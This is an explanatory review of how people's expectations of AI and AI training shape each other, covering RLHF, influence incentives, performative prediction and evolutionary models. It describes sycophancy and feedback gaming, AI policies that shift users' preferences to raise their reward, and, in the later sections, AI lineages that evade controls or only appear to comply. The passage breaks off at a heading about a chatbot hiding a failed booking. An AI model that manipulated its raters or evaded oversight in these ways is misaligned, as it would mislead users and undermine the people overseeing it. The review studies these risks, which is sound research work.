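# How people's expectations of AI and the AI's behavior shape each other

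## What it means for people and AI to adapt to each other

People form and change their expectations of an AI system in response to its behavior, and companies train and revise such systems in response to what people approve of, reject and write. This mutual influence is called co-adaptation. Research on it comes from human-computer interaction, marketing, the psychology of norms and machine learning. In all of these fields, it is hard to tell whether an AI system has come to seem acceptable because it improved or because the people judging it changed.

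Suppose a woman plans trips with a chatbot that often states guesses as facts. It gives a museum's closing time in the same matter-of-fact tone whether or not it has good evidence. In her first month, she arrives to find a museum closed, gets angry and presses the thumbs-down button. Six months later, the chatbot makes such mistakes about as often, but she now shrugs them off.

Her chatbot is not unusual. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues gave exam questions to nine language models from 2023. The models expressed certainty or doubt in only 5% of their answers unless prompted to do so. When they were prompted, 47% of the answers they marked as certain were wrong. In a trivia game, 25 people saw only the opening words of an answer and chose whether to rely on it or look it up. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings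 such as "I'm certain". Companies have since replaced those models, so the error rates are out of date, but people's readiness to trust plain statements is probably changing more slowly.

### What she predicts and what she demands

A mental model is a person's working picture of what an AI can do, how it works and what it is for. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, note that researchers use the term loosely, often interchangeably with "folk theory" or "sensemaking". They give the example of a programmer who wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore (a list of files for version-control software to skip), and so may unknowingly send sensitive data to an outside company.

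People have quite different mental models of the same product. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), some students explained a chatbot's made-up answers by describing it as a statistical predictor of text, while others thought of it as a database that retrieves records. If the traveler thinks the chatbot is a database, she will take a wrong closing time to be an outdated record and assume the next one is probably right. If she thinks it predicts likely text, she should expect a wrong time every so often.

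A person uses her mental model of an AI to form a predictive expectation, a belief about what the AI will do. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reduces the mental model to this expectation. It defines the model as a function m: x → {T, F}, which labels each possible input x by whether the person trusts the AI to be right on it. The paper's example is a doctor who, after a year of using a system that predicts hospital readmissions, has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients.

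A normative expectation is a belief about what the AI should do, while a predictive expectation is a belief about what it will do. English uses "expect" for both, and some researchers confuse them too. In *The Delineation and Interactions of Normative and Predictive Expectations in Customer Satisfaction*, Meirovich and Little (2013) found marketing scholars switching from "will" to "should" within a single paper. They argue that predictive expectations go up or down with each encounter, whereas normative ones apply to a whole category of product, barely react to a single encounter and tend to rise over the years. Licata (2008), in *The consumer's expectation formation process over time*, followed customers and found that their "should" expectations were measurably higher than their "will" expectations.

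A person's acceptance threshold is the worst behavior she will still accept from an AI, and it lies below what she thinks the AI ought to do. The idea comes from *The Nature and Determinants of Customer Expectations of Service* (1993), for which Zeithaml, Berry and Parasuraman ran 16 focus groups with customers of insurers, hotels, repair firms and truck rental companies. They called the threshold "adequate service" and the range between it and desired service the "zone of tolerance". The threshold changes much more readily than the level of service a customer desires. One participant said, "your expectations don't change but your tolerance changes".

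So the traveler's shrug could mean two things. She may have learned that the chatbot guesses, which makes her safer, and she may still think the company should fix it. Or she may have stopped minding. When many people stop minding, the result can be norm drift, which is a lasting, shared change in what people accept from AI that nobody decided on. Norms can also drift toward stricter standards. To tell which explanation fits her, we could ask how many of the next ten closing times she expects to be wrong, and how many wrong ones she would put up with.

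The two kinds of expectation influence each other, which is how learning can turn into drift. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* collects evidence that people confuse what is common with what is allowed. Children aged 4 to 13 who heard that a group usually listens to one kind of music disapproved of a member who listened to another, and some explained that "that's not allowed". Zeithaml and colleagues similarly proposed that customers who predict poor service will settle for less. A later test found no such link. Meirovich and Little suggest this is because customers make allowances for causes outside the provider's control, such as rush hour, but not for the provider's own mistakes. If that carries over to AI, whether the traveler lowers her threshold depends largely on whom she blames. She will lower it if she thinks all chatbots guess and the problem is therefore outside the company's control,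 but not if she thinks this company cut corners.

Researchers can directly measure how people think AI ought to behave. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States how appropriate various ways of splitting money were. They paid a bonus to those who matched the most common answer, so that the answers would reflect a shared norm rather than personal preference. When the recipient had no power to refuse, people judged a split less appropriate if a language model made it on someone's behalf than if a human made the same split. They also considered it more appropriate to reject an offer from a machine. In earlier experiments cited in the paper, the smallest offer people would accept was higher when it came from a language model. At least where money is at stake, people do not automatically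 judge machines more leniently.

### Four ways the gap can close

In the traveler's case, we can imagine that 20 of every 100 facts the chatbot gives her are wrong guesses, while she predicted 5 and would tolerate 10. The gap between expectation and behavior can close in four ways, each of which can raise the average satisfaction score the company sees.

| What happens | In the traveler's case | Why the score can rise |
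| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI improves | Wrong guesses fall from 20 to 8 | The product is better |
| The person learns the truth about it | She now predicts 20 and checks what matters | The errors no longer surprise her |
| Her threshold moves | She now puts up with 25 | The errors no longer bother her |
| Dissatisfied people leave | She cancels her subscription | Her low rating drops out of the average |

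In the row on learning, she can become more satisfied while still thinking that the chatbot should do better, because satisfaction, in the marketing research that Zeithaml and colleagues built on, comes from comparing what people predicted with what they got. If she predicts less, the same performance pleases her more. Average satisfaction also rises when dissatisfied users leave. If 40 users in 100 rate the chatbot 2 out of 5 and the other 60 rate it 4, the average is 3.2. Once the 40 have left, the average is 4.0, even though nobody has changed their mind.

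Ratings can also fall when the product has not changed. Car buyers once saw airbags as a delight and now treat them as standard. Meirovich and Little point out that when norms rise in this way and performance stays the same, people judge quality to be lower. This is why researchers value a frozen model, a version that does not change. If its ratings change, something other than the model must be the cause. Researchers still have to ask users separately what they predict the model will do and what level of performance they would accept, and they have to find the people who quit.

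There is decent evidence that people learn from an AI's errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people who had seen an AI diagram tool make one error bid an average of $0.27 to use it, while those who had seen three errors bid $0.24 and those who had seen five bid $0.21. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, participants often reacted to invented facts by lowering their expectations or changing how they would rely on the system. But people sometimes keep an expectation even after events contradict it, according to *Why expectations do or do not change after expectation violation* (Pinquart, Endres and colleagues, 2021), which compares seven psychological models of how people respond. A person also has to see the error, and confident prose makes errors hard to notice. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* cites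 medical trainees who spotted facts an AI had invented with only 55% accuracy. The traveler may be calm because she no longer catches the mistakes, in which case the gap is as wide as ever.

Real users are hard to place in the table. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. One of them, a medical student the researchers call Sal, asked for investing advice and got an invented figure. He swore at the chatbot at the time and laughed about it later. "It isn't supposed to be reliable," he said, and added that his trust could not break because he had never had any. His remark about trust is a prediction, but "supposed to" expresses a norm, so his answer mixes the two. Nobody had recorded Sal's standards before he began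 using AI, so his calm isn't evidence that they have drifted. Beacock and colleagues favor another explanation for their participants as a group, that they keep using an unreliable tool because it makes them feel more capable and this gain outweighs the errors. If so, their continued use doesn't show that they have stopped minding the errors.

### How each side reaches the other

Experience with an AI shapes people's expectations most directly, but the AI's statements about itself also shape them. Another participant in that study, Rhonda, asked a chatbot to build an investor presentation. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. An AI's tone also affects expectations, as the closing times given to the traveler in a flat tone show. Zeithaml and colleagues add advertising, price and word of mouth, and cite research suggesting that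 advertising has more effect the more ambiguous the evidence about quality is. That should worry anyone who sells an AI that guesses confidently, because users can't easily tell its guesses from facts.

Companies shape some of these expectations knowingly. Vishwarupe, Fléchais and colleagues (2026) interviewed 33 designers, developers and researchers who work on smart-home products at Amazon, Google and Microsoft for *From Rights to Rites*. The interviewees set expectations through default settings, tone of voice, the wording of disclosures and brand stories, such as one that presents the assistant as a companion. One team softened the recording announcements that company policy required so that they would not interrupt conversation. A change in people's expectations is not enough on its own to show that this kind of shaping is manipulation.

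The same interviews show that people also shape AI. Practitioners described reading complaints and usage data, noticing when people drifted away from a product, and then adjusting how much the system does without being asked. "Sometimes extended silence says more than feedback forms," one said. People also influence AI through what they buy and cancel, and through what they write, because language models learn from large collections of human text, some of which is about AI.

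Ratings affect chatbots mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward answers that people rate highly. The model writes several answers to the same question, and people pick the one they prefer. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will like and give each answer a score, called the reward. The developer then adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward is only a number used in this adjustment, and the chatbot does not receive or enjoy anything.

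The reward model's score therefore reflects whatever raters like, for good reasons or bad. Suppose raters compare pairs of equally accurate answers and pick the more confident one 60% of the time. The reward model will learn to score confidence itself more highly, and training will make the AI sound more confident. Zhou and colleagues found this bias in preference data, where raters marked down expressions of uncertainty, and identified RLHF as a key contributor to overconfidence. This is a mild case of feedback gaming, which means getting good ratings by exploiting weaknesses in how people rate rather than by serving them better. Its best-known form is sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. The traveler's thumbs-down did a little to counteract these tendencies, but now that she just shrugs, she no longer provides that correction.

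### A goal or a hazard

One group of researchers treats mutual adaptation as a design goal. Alignment usually means making AI systems act in line with people's goals and values, and current writing such as *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) says they should also meet normative expectations, such as being fair and respectful. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 400 papers and objected that most of this work treats alignment as one-way and human values as static. They proposed bidirectional alignment, which combines "aligning AI to humans" with "aligning humans to AI". The second part means helping people understand, critique, collaborate with and adapt to AI. The approach has since gained followers, and a workshop proposal by Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2026), *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, describes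 alignment as a continuous process in which people also "recalibrate". *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) similarly presents co-adaptation as how human-AI teams build shared mental models.

The opposing worry is that an AI that changes people also changes how they judge it. If a company trains its AI on people's approval and the AI changes what they approve of, higher approval need not mean a better product. In formal models, a training objective creates an "influence incentive" if every best policy under it leaves the person different from how they would be if the AI did nothing. Advocates of bidirectional alignment know about this problem. In a 2024 review, Shen and colleagues warn that systems trained to maximize approval find loopholes, and that preferences are an unreliable guide to what people want because preferences adapt. *Co-Alignment* (2025) reports that mutual adaptation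 made a system 23% more robust in unfamiliar conditions, but the tests used software stand-ins for people, and the paper leaves open how far an AI should be allowed to shape human thinking.

The two camps disagree more about which change to expect from the loop than about the loop itself. Both should be pleased if the traveler adapts by learning when to check. But she could also adapt by no longer caring, which is a problem for the bidirectional program because that counts as "adapting to AI" too. The program's emphasis on critique suggests that this outcome is unwanted, but its definition doesn't rule it out.

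### What each kind of evidence can show

Studying the whole loop takes several kinds of evidence, because each covers only part of it. Experiments on trained models can establish that a given kind of feedback produces a given behavior, but they usually hold the human side fixed or simulate it. Single-session experiments on people can identify what changes an expectation, but not whether the change lasts. Randomized trials lasting weeks can show habits forming, and can also show people leaving if the researchers follow up with those who drop out. Usage records show what very large numbers of people do, but little about why. Repeated ratings and surveys show trends, but they mix together all four ways a gap can close unless the model stays frozen and the questions separate what people think the AI will do from what they think it should do. Interviews can uncover people's reasons, but only for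 those still available to interview. Beacock and colleagues, for example, recruited daily users, so their sample excluded anyone whom the errors had driven away. When a company changes a familiar AI, users' complaints reveal expectations they may not have known they held.

Few studies document adaptation by both people and AI. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works on AI systems that adapt to people. Only 11 observed more than one episode, and only 7 documented adaptation in both directions. Many of the two-way examples in an earlier survey, *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), involve people working with robots or playing a marble-maze game. In these tasks, performance has a clear measure and doesn't depend on anyone's idea of acceptable behavior.

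## Mathematical models of an AI that changes the people who judge it

Few studies have observed people and AI adapting to each other, so it helps to calculate what such a loop would do. In a made-up example, a user wants her chatbot to add a caveat to 80% of its uncertain answers, and it does so for 20%. Each round (say, a month of use followed by an update), her standard moves 30% of the way toward the chatbot's behavior, and retraining moves the chatbot 10% of the way toward her standard. The gap starts at 60 percentage points, so in the first round her standard falls by 18 points and the chatbot's rate rises by 6.

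| Round | Caveats she wants (%) | Caveats it gives (%) | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| 1 | 62 | 26 | 36 |
| 2 | 51.2 | 29.6 | 21.6 |
| 3 | 44.7 | 31.8 | 13.0 |
| Long run | 35 | 35 | 0 |

The gap vanishes, but she moved 45 points and the chatbot only 15. If we swap the two rates, both sides settle at 65. If we hold the chatbot fixed and let her move 40% of the way toward it each round, they settle at 20. The gap shrinks by 40% a round in all three versions, so a company that tracked only dissatisfaction would see the same curve each time and couldn't tell which version it was in.

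The rates are invented. A change of 30% a round is probably too fast for what she thinks the chatbot ought to do, since normative expectations tend to move slowly, but it is more plausible for what she will put up with. The example also leaves out an important feature of training, which usually searches for whatever behavior scores best. If the chatbot can score well by changing the person who gives the scores, training may lead it to do so.

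### When the reward depends on who is judging

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for this case that builds on the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of an agent that acts step by step. An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R that scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over a horizon of H steps.

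In an ordinary MDP the reward function stays the same throughout. Carroll and colleagues let it change, which gives a Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

Here Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how she evaluates the AI's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for taking action a in state s and reaching state s′. The transition function becomes T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), so an action can change the person as well as the world.

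This θ combines predictive expectations, normative expectations and acceptance thresholds. It changes both when a user learns that her chatbot guesses and when she stops minding its guesses, and the model doesn't distinguish between the two. Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to count a change of belief as a change of reward, but they point out that current methods for learning rewards from people don't separate them. They therefore define a person's reward function as whatever such a method would infer from her at the time.

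A DR-MDP is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The natural Bob gives +10 to doing nothing and −100 to conspiracy theories. The converted Bob gives −100 to doing nothing and +100 to conspiracy theories. Suppose that Bob starts out natural and scores each step according to his state at the time.

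| Horizon | Total if the AI always does nothing | Total if it always shows conspiracy theories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |

Over three steps, converting Bob scores 70 points more than doing nothing. It scores 110 points less on the first step and 100 − 10 = 90 points more on each of the other two. No mix of the two actions scores higher. The natural Bob would score the three conspiracy steps at −300, but he scores only the first. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks work much like this, because each click comes from the user as he is at that moment.

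The mathematics of Bob's case also fits the case of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. When she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once she is energized, she does want them, even for times when she will be tired again. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but disapprove of converting Bob. A rule that uses only the states, actions and rewards has to treat the two cases alike, so judgments about which changes in values are legitimate have to come from outside the model.

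If the numbers are right, converting Bob produces more total reward, but that makes it the best choice only if 100 points from the natural Bob are worth as much as 100 points from the converted Bob. It also isn't clear how either Bob should set his numbers. The natural Bob could block the conversion by strengthening his objection to −1,000, the converted Bob could raise his own numbers in reply, and so on indefinitely.

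In another of the paper's examples, which is harder to dismiss, a person in her original state gives the AI 5 points for doing nothing and 0 for influencing her. In her influenced state, she gives it 25 for doing nothing and 20 for influencing her. She prefers that the AI do nothing in both states, but once influenced she scores each option 20 points higher. Over three steps, doing nothing earns the AI 15 points, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. This resembles a falling acceptance threshold, because a person who will accept more may give everything higher scores. An AI trained on her scores would gain by lowering her threshold even if she never wanted it to.

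### Influence compared with doing nothing

People change anyway, so a definition of influence needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, π_noop, which always does nothing. Write P(ξ^θ | π) for the probabilities of the different paths that the person's cognitive state could take under a policy π. The policy influences her if

P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop).

An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it leaves a person with different views than she would otherwise have had. This includes keeping her views the same when they would otherwise have changed. The AI doesn't need to plan the influence, so an accidental side effect of every optimal policy also counts.

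A weakness of this approach is that its baseline, inaction, can be hard to define. "Do nothing" has a clear meaning for a personal trainer, but a news feed has to show something. In an example about clickbait, the paper treats showing ordinary news as inaction and acknowledges that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. Inaction would be at least as hard to define for a chatbot that someone has talked to every day for a year.

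The paper's Theorem 1 extends the arithmetic of Bob's case. It covers finite, deterministic settings where the person starts in cognitive state θ₀, a particular action moves her to θ₁, and she can't go back. (Bob can go back, so he falls just outside it.) Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average reward per step over an unlimited run, with each step scored by the person as she then is. Let s₀ be the starting state, s′ the state just after the influence, and Π₀ the set of policies that never influence her. Suppose some policy π beats all of those by a fixed margin δ > 0:

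r̄(π, s′, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > δ, where the maximum is over all π₀ in Π₀.

Then, for a long enough horizon, scoring each step by the person's current judgment creates an influence incentive. If the changed person would on average give even slightly higher scores than the unchanged person ever would, every optimal policy eventually changes her. Changing her lowers the total score once, but the gain grows with each further step. The theorem does not specify how long the horizon must be.

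An obvious response is to train AI over short horizons. That removes some kinds of influence, because an AI trained over five steps can't learn a strategy that takes ten. It also leaves less time for influence to increase the AI's reward, as in Bob's case when it stops after two steps. But a short horizon can leave out the later harms of influence as well as its benefits. Clickbait gets a click now but disillusions the user later, so a system that looks one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons, but that a longer horizon could also let a recommender learn to addict its users.

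A system that chooses one step at a time can also behave as if it plans ahead. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session, which depends partly on what the system recommends afterward. If a company repeatedly retrains such a predictor on data from its latest version, and the predictions become accurate enough, the system ends up with the same policy as one that plans ahead. Real recommenders don't fully meet the proof's assumptions, but knowing that a system chooses only the next step is still less reassuring than it seems.

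### Eight answers to the question of who should judge

A better choice of judge might settle the matter if the horizon doesn't. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that differ mostly in which version of the person scores each step.

| Objective | How it scores the AI's behavior | Main flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The person at each step scores that step | Favors making her easier to please |
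| Final reward | The person at the end scores everything | Ignores every earlier objection; converting Bob pays even over one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start scores everything | Can lock in her first views, and can still push her away from them |
| Natural shifts reward | Uses the views she would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping her improve on those views; can still create influence incentives |
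| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave her natural path unchanged | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now scores only the next step | Allows clickbait and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of her scores everything | Somebody has to choose the version; can still push her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Accepts only policies that every version rates at least as high as inaction, then picks an efficient one | Often accepts only inaction |

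The flaw in initial reward is the least intuitive. An AI that serves only a person's original wishes can still have a reason to change her. The paper's counterexample, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry. He then finds that he hates it, but the AI keeps encouraging him because it still judges the results by his original ambition. An AI with this objective may also try to prevent change. If Bob was a conspiracy theorist when the company learned his preferences, it would try to keep him one.

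Carroll and colleagues consider standard RLHF closest to final reward, because raters compare answers after reading them, when the answers have already affected them. Flattery or an authoritative tone can then help an answer win. They also list RLHF under myopic reward, because training can treat each answer as a single step. Both matches are loose, and only experiments on trained models can show whether real systems learn to game their raters.

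The last objective in the table is the paper's own proposal. It requires "unambiguous desirability". With EU_θ(π) for the total reward that cognitive state θ expects from policy π, a policy qualifies if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ.

Every version of the person can veto a policy, including versions that only the AI could bring about. From the policies that no version vetoes, ParetoUD picks one that can't be replaced by another that is better for some version of her and worse for none. The AI can therefore influence her in ways that every version would welcome or at least not mind. The drawback is that a single version can block everything except inaction. This happens with both Bob and Diana, so Diana's trainer has to leave her on the couch. The paper suggests that when only inaction passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

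These examples prove that each objective can fail, but not that it usually does. The paper also assumes that we know all of a person's reward functions and how they change, which nobody knows for a real user. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because a person's different selves would still disagree even if we knew them perfectly. That seems right for deciding whom an AI should serve. But predicting how much a particular chatbot will change its users requires the rewards and transition probabilities, which the framework doesn't supply.

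### Retraining on data the model has changed

An AI can change the people who judge it without planning to, because companies retrain models on data that earlier versions helped to create. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied predictions that affect what they predict. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and therefore charges him high interest, which makes him more likely to default.

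Write w for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(w) for the distribution of data that results from putting that model into use. At each round t, the company fits a new model to the data that the current one produced:

wₜ₊₁ = the w that minimizes the average loss ℓ(Z; w), with data Z drawn from D(wₜ).

The loss ℓ measures how badly the model fits the data. A model is "performatively stable" if retraining it on the data that results from its use returns the same model. Whether repeated retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. The constant γ describes how strongly the loss curves upward around its best point, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or parameters change. If ε < γ/β, each retraining multiplies the distance to the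 stable point by at most εβ/γ, and the process converges to a single stable model. For example, with ε = 0.2 and γ = β, the distance falls by at least 80% each round.

If people react more strongly than this, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model's prediction is at least ½ and 1 whenever it is lower, so the retrained model alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Similarly, if users called a cautious chatbot timid and a bold one reckless, the company could keep switching between the two.

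Repeated retraining can settle on a prediction that doesn't have the lowest possible loss, as a coin example in the paper shows. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time if left alone, and each percentage point by which a prediction exceeds 50% adds a fifth of a point to the chance of heads. (The paper uses symbols; these values are illustrative.) A model that predicts 70% raises the true figure to 74%. Retraining makes it predict 74%, which raises the figure to 74.8%, and the process settles at 75%, where the prediction is exactly right. A model that predicts about 83% pushes the true figure up to about 77%, so it is wrong by almost 7 points. Yet its average squared error is lower, about 0.183 compared with 0.1875, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

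Perdomo and colleagues call the second model "performatively optimal" and prove that it lies close to the stable model when the loss is well behaved and people react only weakly. But if the coin stands for people's tastes, neither model is obviously good for them, because the loss function measures only prediction error, not whether anyone is better off. The stable model has nudged people and then described them correctly, while the optimal one has nudged them further because that makes them more predictable, much as converting Bob makes him a better source of reward.

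Constant retraining looks worse from some points of view than from others. Perdomo and colleagues treat it as a natural way to reach an equilibrium. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) emphasizes the period before equilibrium, when each new model shifts the data again and the company is always using a non-optimal model.

Perdomo and colleagues' original framework also gives people no memory, because it assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. This assumption fails for the user who wants caveats. Her standard after a year depends on everything the chatbot did that year, and going back to its first version wouldn't restore her original 80%. Norm drift is lasting by definition, so a framework without memory can't represent it.

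### Incentives that stay hidden until something selects for them

A company might train its AI only on short-term results, hoping that this removes any reason for the AI to change its users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests how reliable this approach is. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behavior. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks more accurately by getting better at predicting or by making its users more predictable. It can make them more predictable by changing what they like or by driving away those who are hard to predict. The second route is one of the four ways the gap between expectation and behavior can close.

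An incentive is present if a behavior would improve performance, revealed if the learner would pick up that behavior given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner actually does it. An incentive can be present for years before a change in the training method reveals it.

In one test, a program had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so zero was the best guess for each. But guessing above 0.5 for one number removed all the randomness from the other in the next round. Ordinary training, which corrects only the current error, almost never found this trick. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The measure of success stayed the same, and each learner still corrected only its current error. But learners that happened to use the trick made smaller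 errors in later rounds, so they were kept and copied, and the trick spread.

Extra selection wasn't always necessary. In a second test, a learner played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raised the reward in the current round, while cooperating raised it in the next. A simple Q-learning algorithm set to maximize only the current round's reward should have defected, but in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Its previous and current moves were usually the same, so its estimate of the current move's value included the benefit of the previous one.

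Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever topic it put at the top, and used the service less if that topic didn't interest them. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and after a few hundred steps usually only one type was left. Among recommenders more than 60% accurate, those trained with the population-based method had changed their users more than equally accurate ones trained in the ordinary way. The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so its existence proves nothing about real users, but they found that selection among learners can speed it up.

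They tried to fix this by rotating learners among separate copies of the environment, so that if one learner changed its users, the next learner would get the benefit. The fix worked well in the two simple tests but failed in the news simulation. That should concern AI companies, because many of them use something like the outer selection step. A company might train several versions of a chatbot on ratings of single answers, test them on the public for a month and keep the version whose users come back most. Although each version would have trained on short-term feedback, the company would be choosing between them based on a month of their effects on people.

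Krueger and colleagues distinguish an AI with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the first, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments. The constrained objective in the table of eight is stricter, because it rules out any policy that changes a person's path, even if a good argument causes the change.

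### Models in which adapting to each other helps

In the models so far, the AI's effect on people is mostly a hazard, but *Co-Alignment* treats it as something to encourage within limits. In its main task, the AI moves through an 8 × 8 grid with obstacles but can see only the 3 × 3 area around it. Its partner, a program standing in for a human, sees the whole map and sends short messages such as compass directions. Both can change how they act and what their messages mean. They reached the goal in 85.5% of attempts when both adapted, compared with 70.3% when only the AI did.

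The training method also limits how far each side may move. For the human side, it adds a penalty of

λ_H · max(0, D_KL(π_H ‖ π_H⁰) − τ_H),

where D_KL measures how far the partner's current behavior π_H is from its starting behavior π_H⁰. Movement within the budget τ_H is free, and beyond it the penalty grows. A matching term limits the AI. This is a looser version of the constraint that Carroll and colleagues considered, since it allows some influence instead of none. It is easy to enforce on a program, but with a real person a company could only estimate how far she had moved, and somebody would still have to decide how far is acceptable.

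The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of mutual adaptation. The one-way version also lacked the learned message code, an automated instructor, and the component that matched the two sides' internal representations, so any of these could account for part of the 15-point difference. In separate runs that varied the system's components and settings, the best variant succeeded only 15.6% of the time, which makes the 85.5% figure hard to interpret.

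A more basic reason adaptation looks harmless here is that reaching the goal earns 50 points however much the partner has changed, so neither side can do better by lowering the other's standards. When a task has a fixed test of success like this, letting people adapt to the AI is much less risky. There is no such test for whether a chatbot adds enough caveats, because the user's own standard is part of what is changing. Episodes in the experiment also lasted at most 80 steps, too few to test for slow drift.

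The newest of these models, in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), works by natural selection instead of training. The basic unit is a copy of an AI, and copies with the same inherited behavior form a lineage. In each cycle of training and deployment, a copy either uses a fraction c of its resources to provide a service to people, which Lo and Zhao call "aligned" behavior, or puts all its resources into producing more copies. With probability p, a shock such as a hardware failure hits all copies at once, and people help some of them recover.

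Lo and Zhao show that helpfulness spreads among AIs only if people favor the copies that helped them. If helpful AI makes people richer and they support all AI equally, unhelpful lineages get the same benefit without giving anything up. When people do favor the copies that helped them, helpfulness can work as insurance, slowing a lineage's growth somewhat in normal times and protecting it in a shock.

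Let s be the probability that people restore a helpful copy after a shock, and 1 − s the probability that they restore an unhelpful one. Let h_A and h_H be the capacities of the AI and of people to restore copies. If people help only after shocks, and s is above ½, selection favors this share of helpful behavior (cut off at 0 and 1):

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1).

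The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is what the lineage loses from people's mistakes, since they sometimes restore unhelpful copies anyway. The third reflects the AI's ability to restore itself, which makes human help less valuable. Suppose, for illustration, that shocks come in one cycle out of ten and helping uses a fifth of a copy's resources. If people never make mistakes and the AI can't restore itself, f* is 50%. If people are right 90% of the time, f* falls to 39%. If the AI also has a quarter of people's capacity to restore copies, f* falls to 11%. If people are right less than about 74% of the time, selection favors no helpfulness at all, even if the AI can't restore itself.

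This model's conditions for mutual adaptation to work out well are demanding and may not last. Lo and Zhao find that AI lineages can escape the need to be helpful by investing in their own recovery, and that even when selection favors some helpfulness, it may be too little for the human population to survive. Strict control doesn't reliably solve the problem. Because people judge AI behavior imperfectly, very strong penalties can favor AI that only appears to comply or that evades the controls.

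The model makes large simplifications, representing human welfare by population growth and leaving out what people expect of AI. The mixtures of helpful and unhelpful behavior that selection favors in the model also require copies to act independently. If all copies of a lineage did the same thing in each cycle, the lineage would lose the insurance of having copies spread across both behaviors, and selection would generally favor a single behavior. This matters because copies of one chatbot share their weights and often behave alike.

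Still, the quantity s, how accurately people reward the AI that serves them well, has a counterpart in ordinary use. A traveler who no longer notices or reports her chatbot's wrong guesses lowers s a little. Lo and Zhao argue that people have an ongoing reason to let s fall, because checking an AI takes effort while the benefits of better AI go to everyone. For example, a user who reports a wrong closing time spends her own time but mostly helps other travelers.

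## Experiments on models: learning from user approval and from what people write about AI

Mathematical models can show that an AI would get more approval by influencing the people who judge it, but they can't show whether ordinary training would produce that behavior. To find out, researchers have trained language models on people's reactions or on simulated ones. Others have studied a slower process, in which later models learn people's expectations from stories, forecasts and news reports about AI.

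### How a chatbot learned to hide a failed booking

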